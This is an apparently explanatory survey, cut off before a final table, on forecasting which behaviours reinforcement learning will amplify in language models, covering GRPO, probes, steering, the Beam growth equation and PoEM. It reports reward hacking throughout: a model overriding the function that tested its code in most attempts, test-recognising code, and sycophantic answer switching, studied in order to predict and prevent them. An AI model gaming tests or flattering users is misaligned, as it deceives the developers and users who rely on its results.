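# Predicting what reinforcement learning will amplify by inspecting base model internals

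## What is to be predicted, and from what evidence

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a late stage in the training of a language model. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the well-graded ones more likely. Developers use RL to improve reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. It also changes the frequency of behaviours nobody meant to teach, such as flattering the user or gaming a test. Researchers have recently begun to study whether they can predict which behaviours RL will make more common by examining a model before RL starts or during its first steps. Some studies examine the model's internal computations, while others use only what the model writes.

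Running RL to find out what it amplifies can take a lot of time and compute. The RL training for Reflection's Beam model took four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs and produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers must also restart training whenever they change the reward, which is why Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, look for a way to preview the result without running the training.

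Checks after training can miss a problem too. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Three days later the company began to withdraw it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI named a new reward signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as one likely contributor and admitted that none of its deployment tests had tracked sycophancy.

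### From base model to RL

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Beam's pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text. Because human text contains proofs, flattery and fraud, a base model can produce some of each.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next, training the model to imitate example responses so that it picks up the format and manner of an assistant. RL follows. OpenAI says it first fine-tunes a base model on ideal responses from people or existing models, then has the model write answers, rates them with several reward signals at once, and makes the higher-rated answers more likely.

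Much of the work on reasoning and coding uses outcome-based RL, which rewards a whole attempt by its result without grading the steps in between. For a program, the result might be whether it passes its tests.

In classical RL, a system often starts out acting at random, whereas a language model already strongly favours some responses over others. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) makes this difference central to its account. The algorithm can only score what the model writes, so responses the model already favours get many more chances at reward than those it almost never writes. This is the main reason to expect the starting model to contain any information about the outcome, though researchers dispute whether RL can also build abilities that the model lacked.

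### One step of GRPO

Many of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is likely to go. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts with one another.

For example, the model might write four attempts at one programming problem and get test scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25. An attempt's advantage is its score minus that average, so the passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the passing attempt somewhat more likely and the failing ones somewhat less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

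The usual version, as in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), also divides by the spread of scores within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. The standard deviation of the scores 1, 0, 0, 0 is about 0.43, so dividing by it gives advantages of roughly 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Some variants omit this division, including Dr. GRPO, which *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes. The choice matters for rare successes, since a single success in a group of sixteen has an advantage of 0.94 without the division and 3.87 with it.

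If all four attempts fail or all four pass, every advantage is 0 and the group provides no learning signal. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred will produce a group with both passes and failures only about 4% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a model that solves it half the time. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) base a forecast on this by calculating, before training, the expected number of groups that contain a success.

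Credit within an attempt is also crude. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that under an outcome reward, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler. If an attempt that passed happened to open with a joke, the update makes the joke more likely too. If jokes have nothing to do with passing, failed attempts will also contain them, and over many groups the effects roughly cancel. But if attempts with jokes score even slightly better on average, for whatever reason, the effects add up and jokes become more common along with the skill. The speed depends on how common the trait already is and how large its reward advantage is, which the Beam developers write as an equation.

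### Reward hacking and sycophancy

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines reward hacking as earning high reward without completing the intended task. In coding, hidden tests are a proxy for the intended task, which is to repair the program correctly. A model can pass these tests and leave the program broken by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. GRPO gives that attempt the same 0.75 as a genuine repair.

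Sycophancy is siding with the user's stated view against the evidence or the model's own answer. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, measure a simple form of it by taking multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly, adding a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" where B is wrong, and counting how often the model switches to B. A reward that reflects human approval can favour this behaviour, but Gupta and colleagues find that the effect of such hints also grows in RL stages that reward verifiably correct results. The reward's description is therefore a poor basis for predicting whether RL will amplify sycophancy.

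### Looking inside a model

While a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) points to a large body of evidence that concepts and behaviours correspond to directions in the space of these activations. An interpretable direction is called a feature.

A probe is a simple classifier, often a linear or logistic regression, trained to predict a property from a model's activations. To build one for refusal, researchers collect activations on prompts the model refused and prompts it answered, then fit a direction that separates the two sets. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained without such labels to reconstruct each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

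Both tools give correlational evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the refusal case to explain this limit. An accurate probe shows that refusal can be read from a layer, but does not show whether that layer helps produce it, because something earlier in the network may cause both the refusal and the pattern the probe detects. Autoencoder feature names call for similar caution, since automatic descriptions can score well even on random structure.

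Causal evidence requires an intervention, such as steering. Researchers add a direction, called a steering vector, to the activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a common way to compute the vector, which is to subtract the activations on one kind of text from those on its opposite. If adding the vector changes how often the model refuses, the direction influences refusal, at least on the prompts tested. However, Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe read a direction accurately but steering along it did not reliably change behaviour.

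Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A circuit is a small set of components, often attention heads, that together produce a behaviour. Researchers commonly look for circuits with activation patching, in which they copy one component's output from one run of the model into another and check whether the answer changes. Gupta and colleagues run the model with the hint present, replace a head's output with its output from a run without the hint, and count how often the right answer returns.

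That evidence is causal only if certain assumptions hold. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists some that patching studies rely on, such as that the chosen components cover every causal path and that the patch does not activate an otherwise dormant parallel circuit. Some behaviours also have a compact direction but no compact circuit. In one mode of sycophancy that *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines, injecting a few directions recovers nearly all of the behaviour, yet no attention head specialises in it.

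All of this evidence concerns the model before RL. Steering with a vector can show that a behaviour responds to a push, but not whether the reward will push that way. The usual preference for causal over correlational evidence is also weaker when the aim is prediction. A correlational probe would forecast well if its reading before RL tracked the outcome across many runs, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. The argument for causal evidence is that it is more likely to hold under a new reward or in a new model, where developers most want a forecast.

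### What counts as a forecast

A prediction is a forecast only if it is made before anyone knows how the training run turned out. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes a protocol in which researchers complete every measurement and classification of the base model before they observe any result of post-training. In much of the work on RL and model internals, researchers instead compare a model before and after RL and use a difference they find to explain the behaviour.

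OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains a model's habit after it appeared, rather than predicting it. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Months later, the company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. Staff compared outputs from RL training that contained creature words with outputs for the same task that did not, and found that this reward tended to favour those with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. The explanation is convincing, but the method did not require waiting for the launch. The same comparison on outputs from before the RL run might have exposed the reward's bias, but the company had no reason to count uses of "goblin" then.

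Some results fall between explaining a single case and making a forecast. The *Beam Model Technical Report* takes its measurements at step 0, before the first update, but its formula also needs a learning constant, which the developers fitted on one completed run and reused for others. Testing such a formula on further runs gives much stronger evidence than explaining a single case, but weaker evidence than a forecast if the results are already available, because whoever picks the formula can unintentionally pick one that fits them.

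Predictions also differ in whether their evidence comes from a model's outputs or its internals. Output evidence includes the text a model writes, the scores of that text, and the probabilities the model assigns to it. Hamidieh and colleagues use only outputs. They predict the result of RL on a new reward by combining the probabilities from models already trained with RL on other rewards. Internal evidence comes from activations, weights and circuits.

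It also matters whether the model being measured is the base model or the starting checkpoint, where the RL run begins. In many studies, the starting checkpoint has already gone through SFT. Beam's forecasts start from such a checkpoint. The model at first rarely abstained when it did not know an answer, so the developers built an SFT set with 66% abstentions to give RL something to reinforce. Anyone forecasting abstention from the base model would also have had to predict that the developers would do this.

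Finally, a prediction may concern whether a behaviour changes, in which direction, when, or by how much. Someone who had studied the Nerdy reward in advance could have predicted that creature words would become more common under that personality. The size of the increase would have been much harder to predict, as would its spread to conversations without the Nerdy prompt, where OpenAI found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion. A developer who wants to repair a reward may need to know only the direction, but anyone deciding when to inspect a run needs the timing.

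### The baseline: sample and score

The obvious way to guess which behaviours reinforcement learning will amplify is to sample the starting checkpoint on the training tasks, score the attempts with the planned reward, and record how often each behaviour occurs and whether attempts that show it score higher. The Beam developers measured these quantities from a few dozen scored groups, which took very little compute compared with 100 million attempts.

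The usual measure of success on a task is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to checkpoints from different points in pretraining and found that those with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. A probe or circuit is therefore useful for forecasting only if it predicts better than pass@k measured before RL, or improves the prediction when combined with it.

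Other methods could do better than sampling. Qu points out that finite sampling cannot distinguish a behaviour of zero probability from a very rare one. If a model cheats once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 1,000 will contain no cheating about nine times out of ten. A training run of 100 million attempts would contain some 10,000 instances even if the rate never rose. Sampling also depends on a grader that checks for the right behaviour, and the goblins were missed for lack of one.

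Checkpoints with the same average score can also respond differently to RL. When the Beam developers rewrote the reasoning examples in their SFT data to be more concise and less templated, the new checkpoint scored the same as the old one on an in-house conversation test but improved much faster under the same RL recipe. A more detailed measure of the outputs, such as the spread of scores within each group, might have revealed the difference before RL. The difference may also have been visible only inside the model.

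## How the reward changes the frequency of a behaviour

Sampling and scoring the starting checkpoint measures how common each behaviour is and how much better or worse it scores than the alternatives. A forecast also needs a rule for how RL changes a behaviour's frequency given those measurements. A textbook formula gives the point where training would settle if it ran forever. An equation from the Beam developers gives the rate at which a behaviour's frequency changes during training.

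### Where training would settle

Many RL methods penalise the model for drifting from the starting checkpoint. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones and is zero when the two agree. Training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β penalises drift more heavily.

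Suppose the model could adopt any distribution over answers at all. The best one then has a simple form, which Hamidieh and colleagues take as their starting point:

$$p^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting checkpoint gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that answer, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward.

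If answers with some behaviour all earn Δ more reward than answers without it, the odds of the behaviour grow by a factor of exp(Δ/β). With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A behaviour that starts at one attempt in a thousand would end at about 96%, and one that starts at one in a million would end at about 2%. With β = 0.5, the factor is only 7.4, and the one-in-a-thousand behaviour would stay below 1%. A behaviour that starts at a probability of exactly zero stays there whatever the reward.

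When rewards vary among the answers that share a behaviour, the behaviour's frequency at the optimum depends on the average of exp(r/β), not the average reward. In Beam's training on factual questions, a correct answer earned 1, declining to answer earned 0.5, and a wrong answer earned 0. On a question the model gets right half the time, answering and declining both earn 0.5 on average. But with β = 0.1, the average of exp(r/β) is about 11,000 for answering and 148 for declining, so the optimal policy almost always answers, and answers correctly. This is a strange forecast for a model that does not know the answer, and it comes from assuming that the model can adopt any distribution, including one that picks out exactly the right answers.

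The bigger limitation for forecasting is that the formula doesn't account for training time. Behaviours that start at 0.1% and at 10% may both approach 100% at the optimum, but a run of a few hundred updates may bring only the one that started at 10% close to that level.

### How fast a behaviour moves

The *Beam Model Technical Report* bases its equation on population genetics, where the spread of a variant depends on how common it is and how much advantage it gives.

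Let π be the prevalence of a behaviour, meaning the share of attempts that show it. Measure rewards in units of the spread within a group, as GRPO does when it divides by the standard deviation. Let g be the selective advantage, the gap in average reward between attempts with the behaviour and attempts without it. If attempts without it average $a$, attempts with it average $a + g$, and the whole group averages $a + \pi g$. Subtracting the group average gives the mean advantage of each kind:

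$$\text{with the behaviour: } (1-\pi)g \qquad\qquad \text{without it: } -\pi g$$

At π = 0.02, attempts with the behaviour have a mean advantage of 0.98g and the rest have −0.02g.

Each attempt pushes the model towards itself in proportion to its advantage. The total push on a behaviour is therefore its share of attempts times its mean advantage, and the Beam developers write the resulting gain in log-weight per batch as

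$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\cdot\pi\cdot\bar{A}$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the mean advantage and κη is a single learning constant for the training recipe. The behaviour gains κηπ(1−π)g. The alternatives make up a share 1−π of the attempts and have a mean advantage of −πg, so they lose exactly the same amount. The log-odds of the behaviour, $L = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, is the difference between the two log-weights, which is where the factor of 2 comes from:

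$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

A behaviour becomes more frequent if its g is positive, becomes less frequent if g is negative, and stays near its frequency after SFT if g is close to zero. The speed of the change also depends on π(1−π), which is largest when the behaviour appears in 50% of attempts and tiny when it is rare, because a behaviour that appears in few attempts contributes little to the batch's update.

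Set 2κηg to 1 and hold it there. Integrating the equation gives the number of batches a behaviour needs to climb from a starting prevalence π₀ to 50%:

$$T = \frac{1}{\pi_0} - \frac{1}{1-\pi_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}$$

| Starting prevalence | Initial growth in log-odds per batch | Batches to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.0020 | 511 |
| 2% | 0.0196 | 57 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 6.5 |

For rare behaviours the 1/π₀ term dominates, so a behaviour ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as long to become common. A behaviour that starts at 2% takes 26 batches to reach 4% and about 50 to reach 20%, but then fewer than seven more to reach 50%. The training curve would look nearly flat and then jump, so an observer might well conclude that the model had only just acquired the behaviour.

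In the ordinary replicator equation of evolutionary theory, the log-odds grow at a constant rate, so take-off time rises only with the logarithm of rarity. Beam's extra factor of π(1−π) means that rarity delays take-off far more. The factor also slows the removal of unwanted behaviours, because the rarer a behaviour becomes, the fewer attempts there are to penalise. With 2κηg = −1, a behaviour takes about 51 batches to fall from 2% to 1% and another 101 to fall from 1% to 0.5%. Some of the behaviour remains and can grow again if the reward changes.

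The 1/π rule assumes that g stays fixed, which is reasonable when most of the spread in rewards comes from something other than the behaviour. The rule does not hold for a trick that passes when everything else fails, because the trick itself creates the spread, which shrinks as the trick gets rarer. Dividing by a smaller spread increases the trick's advantage, so in a very large group g rises from 2.5 at a prevalence of 20% to 7.1 at 2%. Take-off time then grows only as 1/√π, and a trick ten times rarer takes about three times as long. Real groups are small, which caps the advantage of a single success, and once most groups contain no success, the 1/π rule applies again.

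### How well the Beam equation forecasts

The developers' main numerical test concerns reward, using a companion equation. If each attempt's log-probability rises in proportion to its own advantage, the average reward R rises at a rate of

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Reward climbs while attempts at the same task still differ in quality and stalls when they all score alike. With κη fitted on a single run, the developers compared predicted with realised gains for each component of the reward across 318 runs. The correlation was 0.79. For the pass@k ceiling alone it was 0.46. Squaring those figures, a straight-line fit on the equation's predictions accounts for about 62% of the variation in gains, against 21% for the ceiling.

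That is a large improvement on a sensible baseline, and it uses outputs alone. But a correlation does not measure calibration, because predictions that were all double the true values would correlate just as well. The 318 runs also came from one laboratory developing one model, so they are far from 318 independent tests, and the developers do not state whether they chose the equation before they had the results.

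The figure of 0.79 also does not carry over to the equation for behaviours, because the two equations give very different results for rare events. If the behaviour is success itself on a pass-or-fail task, then at a success rate of 50% the reward equation gives growth of 0.5κη per batch and the behaviour equation gives 0.25κη, which is close enough given how rough both are. At 1% they give about 0.1κη and 0.002κη, a fiftyfold difference. The 318 runs therefore provide little evidence about whether a rare hack becomes common on the schedule in the table above.

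The evidence for the behaviour equation is weaker. Using the same fitted constant and only step-0 measurements, the developers forecast whether misbehaviours caught by their graders would grow or shrink under different reward functions. They report that the forecasts had the correct direction, and they plot observed rates against the forecast range, but they don't publish a hit rate. They acted on the predictions by adding filters and changing rewards to suppress template-heavy answers and needless Markdown formatting. Those habits are presumably fairly common at the start of RL, and behaviours that are common at the start are the easiest to predict with the equation.

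A single g per behaviour can also hide differences between questions. Declining to answer earns 0.4 less than answering on a question the model gets right 90% of the time, and 0.4 more on one it gets right 10% of the time. The average g over equal numbers of both is zero, so the equation predicts no change in how often the model declines, even though RL should make it decline less on the first kind and more on the second. In Beam's results on factual questions, wrong answers became rarer while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed roughly stable, which suggests this kind of selective change. A forecaster would need to measure g separately for each kind of question.

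κη may also vary between checkpoints. It is supposed to depend only on the training recipe, but rewriting Beam's SFT examples sped up RL under an unchanged recipe. Unless a wider spread of rewards at step 0 explains the speedup, κη depends on the checkpoint too, and a value fitted on one run can't safely be reused for the next. The reward can also change during a run. When Beam was trained on coding and other agentic tasks, the developers updated the judge's rules against reward hacking as the model discovered new hacks, so a g measured at step 0 could be out of date later in the same run.

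### How much SFT has already settled

The equation starts from an SFT checkpoint, and for some models, simply forecasting no change from that checkpoint would apparently not be far wrong. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) describes an experiment on versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. The researchers applied only the SFT stage, then compared the results with the production models. The two sets scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful requests, and a coding task that offered a chance to cheat. They also behaved similarly on 50,000 real user prompts. The researchers had not expected this and do not extend the claim to other model families. *SFT Also Drives Safety Eval Results in Olmo 3* (2026), a post by F. Cairns that the Beam developers cite, makes a similar case for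 an open model.

In the equation, a behaviour's frequency barely changes if g is close to zero or if the behaviour is too rare for the run to shift. Both conditions depend on the reward and the length of the run, so a behaviour that is stable under Gemini's RL may not be stable under another reward. The Beam developers found the SFT checkpoint predictive, but they also saw prevalence change dramatically during RL. They cite *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), which reports an extreme case.

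Wong and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model redefine the function that tested its code. Before training, the model used or tried to use this trick in 0.09% of attempts. After 200 steps of GRPO, it passed only because of the trick in about 79% of attempts, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but overrode the tests anyway. With the loophole closed, the same training left the rate at about zero. Both runs started from the same model, so the trick's initial frequency alone could not have predicted the different outcomes.

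The timing loosely fits the equation. Each batch contained 256 attempts, so at a rate of 0.09%, only about one batch in four would contain a hack or an attempted hack. The model took about 80 to 100 steps to discover the loophole and exploit it regularly, which is consistent with the flat start expected from the equation. However, nobody fitted the equation to these runs, and other growth laws could also produce this kind of delay.

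To estimate π, a forecaster has to sample the checkpoint rather than rely on the SFT data, because a dataset that appears clean can still produce a checkpoint with an unwanted trait. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) reports that removing examples of such a trait from the SFT data often works surprisingly badly, for traits including expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

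Training stages between SFT and RL can also reverse the effect of SFT on a behaviour's frequency. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) tracks how often a model from the open Olmo 3 family writes that it suspects it is being tested. SFT raises the rate substantially, probably because the SFT examples contain such remarks. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, sharply reduces it, and outcome-based RL then raises it again. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* finds a similar reversal in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, where values related to safety strengthen during SFT and weaken during DPO. In a pipeline like this, the equation should use the prevalence measured after DPO, and even the direction of the change since SFT would be hard to guess.

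### Changing the starting frequency on purpose

Comparisons between existing models confound starting frequency with size, training data and many other factors. Clay and colleagues avoided this by setting the frequency themselves. They chose a deliberately trivial target behaviour, producing an exact film quotation about a box of chocolates. They used SFT to make the quotation more likely in one set of models and to reduce its frequency to nearly 0% in another. They then ran RL with a reward for producing the exact string and a penalty on length, so that the model could not succeed by producing long, rambling output.

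Models that had learned the quotation in SFT quickly reached the maximum reward, while those that had unlearned it never produced it during RL and so had no reward to learn from. Of the unmodified models, Qwen2-7B began at about 3.5% and learned the behaviour after 40 steps without progress, while Qwen3-1.7B began at about 0.5% and never learned it. A similar bottleneck appeared when the researchers rewarded correct answers to a single competition mathematics problem.

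Clay and colleagues interpret the contrast between 3.5% and 0.5% as a strict threshold. Under the Beam equation, however, the rarer behaviour might simply take longer to amplify. If g and κη were the same in both models, it would need six or seven times as long, or roughly 250 to 280 steps instead of 40, and a run that stopped before then would look like a failure. The two models also differ in size and generation, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether there is a true threshold or only a long wait. The distinction may not matter much to a developer planning a run of fixed length, but it matters a great deal when extrapolating from a short trial to a long production run.

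Clay and colleagues also tried rewards with partial credit. The reward for the quotation depended on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's answer into the target. A judge gave credit on the mathematics problem for any of five valid intermediate steps. They conclude that RL with such rewards can teach behaviours that the starting model had a negligible chance of producing.

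This is consistent with the equation, but it changes what a forecaster has to measure. Some answers at step 0 are already slightly closer to the quotation, and they score slightly better, so they become more frequent. Once they are common, the model produces answers that are closer still, and each small improvement can satisfy the equation in turn. A forecaster who searched the step-0 samples only for the complete quotation would have found none and predicted no change. Reward hacks can develop the same way wherever a partial hack earns part of the reward. A step-0 search should therefore look for harmless-looking fragments that already score slightly above average.

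### Forecasting from earlier RL runs

The Beam equation applies to one behaviour at a time, and someone has to specify that behaviour first. Hamidieh and colleagues avoid this limitation with PoEM (Product of Experts Mixing), which predicts an entire trained model. Anyone can then sample from the predicted model and look for unexpected behaviours.

The method comes from rearranging the formula for the KL-regularised optimum. Suppose a model has already gone through RL on reward $r_k$ and reached that optimum, with answer probabilities $p_k$. Then

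$$\log p_k(y\mid x) - \log p_0(y\mid x) = \frac{r_k(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z_k(x)$$

The change in an answer's log-probability is thus its reward multiplied by a constant, plus a shift that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, RL on it would therefore change log-probabilities by the same weighted sum of the old models' changes, up to a constant for each prompt. For example, a reward that is 0.7 times a formality score plus 0.3 times a readability score would change them by 0.7 times the change in the formality model plus 0.3 times the change in the readability model, up to that constant.

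The weights are usually unknown, so Hamidieh and colleagues estimate them. They sample several answers to each of a small set of prompts, score them with the new reward, and subtract each prompt's average, which removes the constants. A linear regression then finds the weights on the log-probability changes that best reproduce the scores. On held-out samples, they measure the share of variation in the new reward that the existing models can account for, which they call a coverage score. When coverage is low, they recommend training a new model instead of trusting the forecast. To generate text, they blend the models' probabilities for each next token, which only approximates the formula for whole answers.

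Most of their language experiments use Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with 20 rewards computed directly from the text, such as vocabulary diversity and readability. Others use learned reward models, mathematics problems and tool use. For each target reward, they compared the forecast with a model trained on that reward with RL. When the target mixed rewards from the existing set, PoEM recovered most of the gain in reward, often with errors no larger than the difference between two RL runs on the same target. In mathematics it predicted both accuracy and answer length, while a model trained on either reward alone matched at most one of them. Results on new rewards depended on how well the existing set covered them.

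The 20 models' weight changes were nearly unrelated to one another, but the resulting changes in answer probabilities varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. Training the same starting checkpoint on different rewards therefore changed its answer probabilities in overlapping ways. We would expect this if the checkpoint had a limited number of behaviours that are easy to amplify, although 20 scores computed from text are not a broad sample of possible rewards.

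Predicting how far the model moves needed a further correction. With the 20 text-based rewards, the training recipes discard the reward's scale, so a model moves about the same distance from its starting point whatever the reward. When the component models are blended, their changes partly cancel, which leaves the blend too close to the starting point. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore multiply the combined change by an estimated factor.

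PoEM can miss reward hacking even when its coverage score is high. If the new reward contains a loophole that none of the old rewards had, no existing model will have learned to exploit it. If the calibration samples also contain no hacks, the new reward looks ordinary on them and coverage comes out high. The blended model then behaves well, but a model actually trained on the new reward may exploit the loophole. PoEM also needs several finished RL runs from the same starting checkpoint, so it is much more useful to a developer who often changes rewards than to one planning a first run.

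### Behaviours that grow without being rewarded

Random rewards are a hard test for any of these rules. When rewards don't depend on the answers, every behaviour has g = 0, so the Beam equation predicts no change. But in 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that RL improved the mathematics scores of Qwen models both with random rewards and with rewards for wrong answers. Rewarding wrong answers should make g negative for correct ones, so the equation predicts fewer correct answers in that case, the opposite of the reported result.

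Clay and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to the combination of the starting model and the prompts. Answers the model already favours come up more often, so they receive more of the random rewards. On a narrow set of mathematics prompts, where the favoured answer is often correct, this can strengthen the model's existing tendencies and raise its score. On a broad set of prompts, they argue, random rewards reinforce many different behaviours, and the model becomes less certain and less capable.

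One experiment tested whether the effect of random rewards depends on the training prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Olmo 3 received rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1, on either 100 mathematics prompts (narrow) or 10,000 mixed prompts (broad). Olmo 3 was chosen for contrast because it lacks Qwen's strong mathematical habits and its scores do not rise under random rewards. The reported effect depended on the prompts. Narrow training can improve performance within its domain if the model already gives the correct answer a high probability, while broad training makes outputs more random and degrades ability.

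The explanation seems incomplete. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a common answer collects more random penalties as well as more random rewards, and the two cancel on average. The remaining random fluctuations, analogous to genetic drift, do not favour common answers over rare ones by themselves, so something else must create that bias.

Clipping is a plausible explanation. PPO and standard GRPO stop pushing a token's probability further up or down once it has moved too far, typically about 20%, from its value at the start of the batch. A token that starts at 90% can never reach its upper limit of 108%, but it can reach its lower limit of 72%. A token that starts at 2% can reach both. When an algorithm makes several updates on the same batch, random pushes will therefore tend to favour tokens that were already likely. This would help a model whose usual answer is right and harm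 one whose usual answer is wrong, which fits the condition that Clay and colleagues identify. It would also mean that the Beam equation is missing a term that depends on the starting frequency and the algorithm but not on the reward.

A behaviour can also become more frequent because it occurs alongside something the reward favours. Wong and colleagues found this while trying to stop the test-overriding hack. In one set of runs, they used a perfect detector to remove every successful hack from the update, so that no hack could reinforce itself. They expected the rate of hacking to stay at zero, but it rose to 0.9%. Their explanation is that attempts which solved the problem and also overrode the tests stayed in the data and earned full reward. This made overriding tests more common, and some of the resulting overrides were outright hacks. When they penalised hacks instead of removing them,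 making g negative, the rate stayed at about zero.

Beam's training produced a milder case. Some tool-use tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information, and the model then began to ask needless follow-up questions in ordinary conversation. Measuring g only on conversational prompts would not have revealed the cause, because the reward for asking came from the tool-use tasks. The developers addressed this by adding graders to the conversational reward that penalised unnecessary questions and clarifications offered in place of an answer.

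## How often the starting model must already succeed

RL can only reward what the model writes, so a forecaster needs to know how rare a behavior can be before a given run fails to amplify it. The film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues left open whether there is a real threshold or whether rarer behaviors just take longer to amplify. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues studied this question using models small enough to pretrain from scratch, which let them set the behavior's starting rate through the pretraining data.

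### A puzzle world with a known starting rate

In their text puzzles, a player meets an obstacle, such as a locked chest, with two tools beside it. The usual tool, here a key, works four times in five. In some games the lock has changed, and then the key never works and the other tool, a hammer, always does. The game prints "nothing" after every failure, so a failed key could mean bad luck or a changed lock. If 5% of locks have changed, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a changed lock after $k$ failures as

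$$P(\text{changed}\mid k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95\times 0.2^k}$$

This probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. On the last allowed try, the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes about 44%, so a good player tries the key twice and then switches.

The researchers generated nine million games by a scripted player who switches with these probabilities, and trained a 10.7-million-parameter model on them. They then ran GRPO with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. After two failures, the base model chose the hammer 56% of the time, and RL raised this to 77%. After one failure, when switching is premature, RL lowered the hammer's share from 22% to 10%. The key earns most of the reward over all games, but RL still moved each decision towards the better choice, because the model used both tools often enough for RL to compare their rewards.

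To make timely switching rare, the researchers had a different scripted player play most of the pretraining games. This player switches only after four failures, which is too late to earn the reward. Nine of ten runs with small groups learned the timely switch when it made up 1 in 23 decisions in those games, but none of 90 runs learned it when it made up 1 in 232 or fewer. RL even reduced the small probability that the base model assigned to the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

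That decline differs from the slow growth that the Beam equation predicts for any behaviour with a positive selective advantage, probably because the equation describes an average. Most batches contain no win with the hammer, and the rewards for the key in those batches make the hammer slightly less likely. A batch with several hammer wins would make it much more likely, but a short run may not include one.

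Near the boundary, runs tended to learn to switch to the alternative tool for all the rules or for none. The researchers tested nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. Of 210 runs at seven levels of rarity, 138 learned to switch for none of the rules, 53 for all nine, and 19 fell in between. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because RL had reinforced a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure. A forecaster who looked only at that rule would have predicted no change.

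### Counting successful groups

A group of attempts teaches GRPO nothing if every attempt fails. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of succeeding by means of the rare behaviour, a group of $N$ attempts contains at least one such success with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. Over a run of $G$ groups, the expected number of successful groups is

$$D = G\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)$$

The standard run in the puzzle world made 200 updates on 512 attempts each, or 6,400 groups of 16. If p is 0.0005, each group has a 0.8% chance of containing a success, so the expected number of groups with a success is about 51. If p is 0.00005, it is about 5.

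Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated D from the base model for each of 400 runs. They said that a run took off if it learned more than half of the nine rules, and fitted a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{take-off}) = 1-\exp\left(-\exp(-5.75 + 3.47\log_{10} D)\right)$$

The odds are even at about 35 successful groups. For 6,400 groups of 16, the curve gives the following chances:

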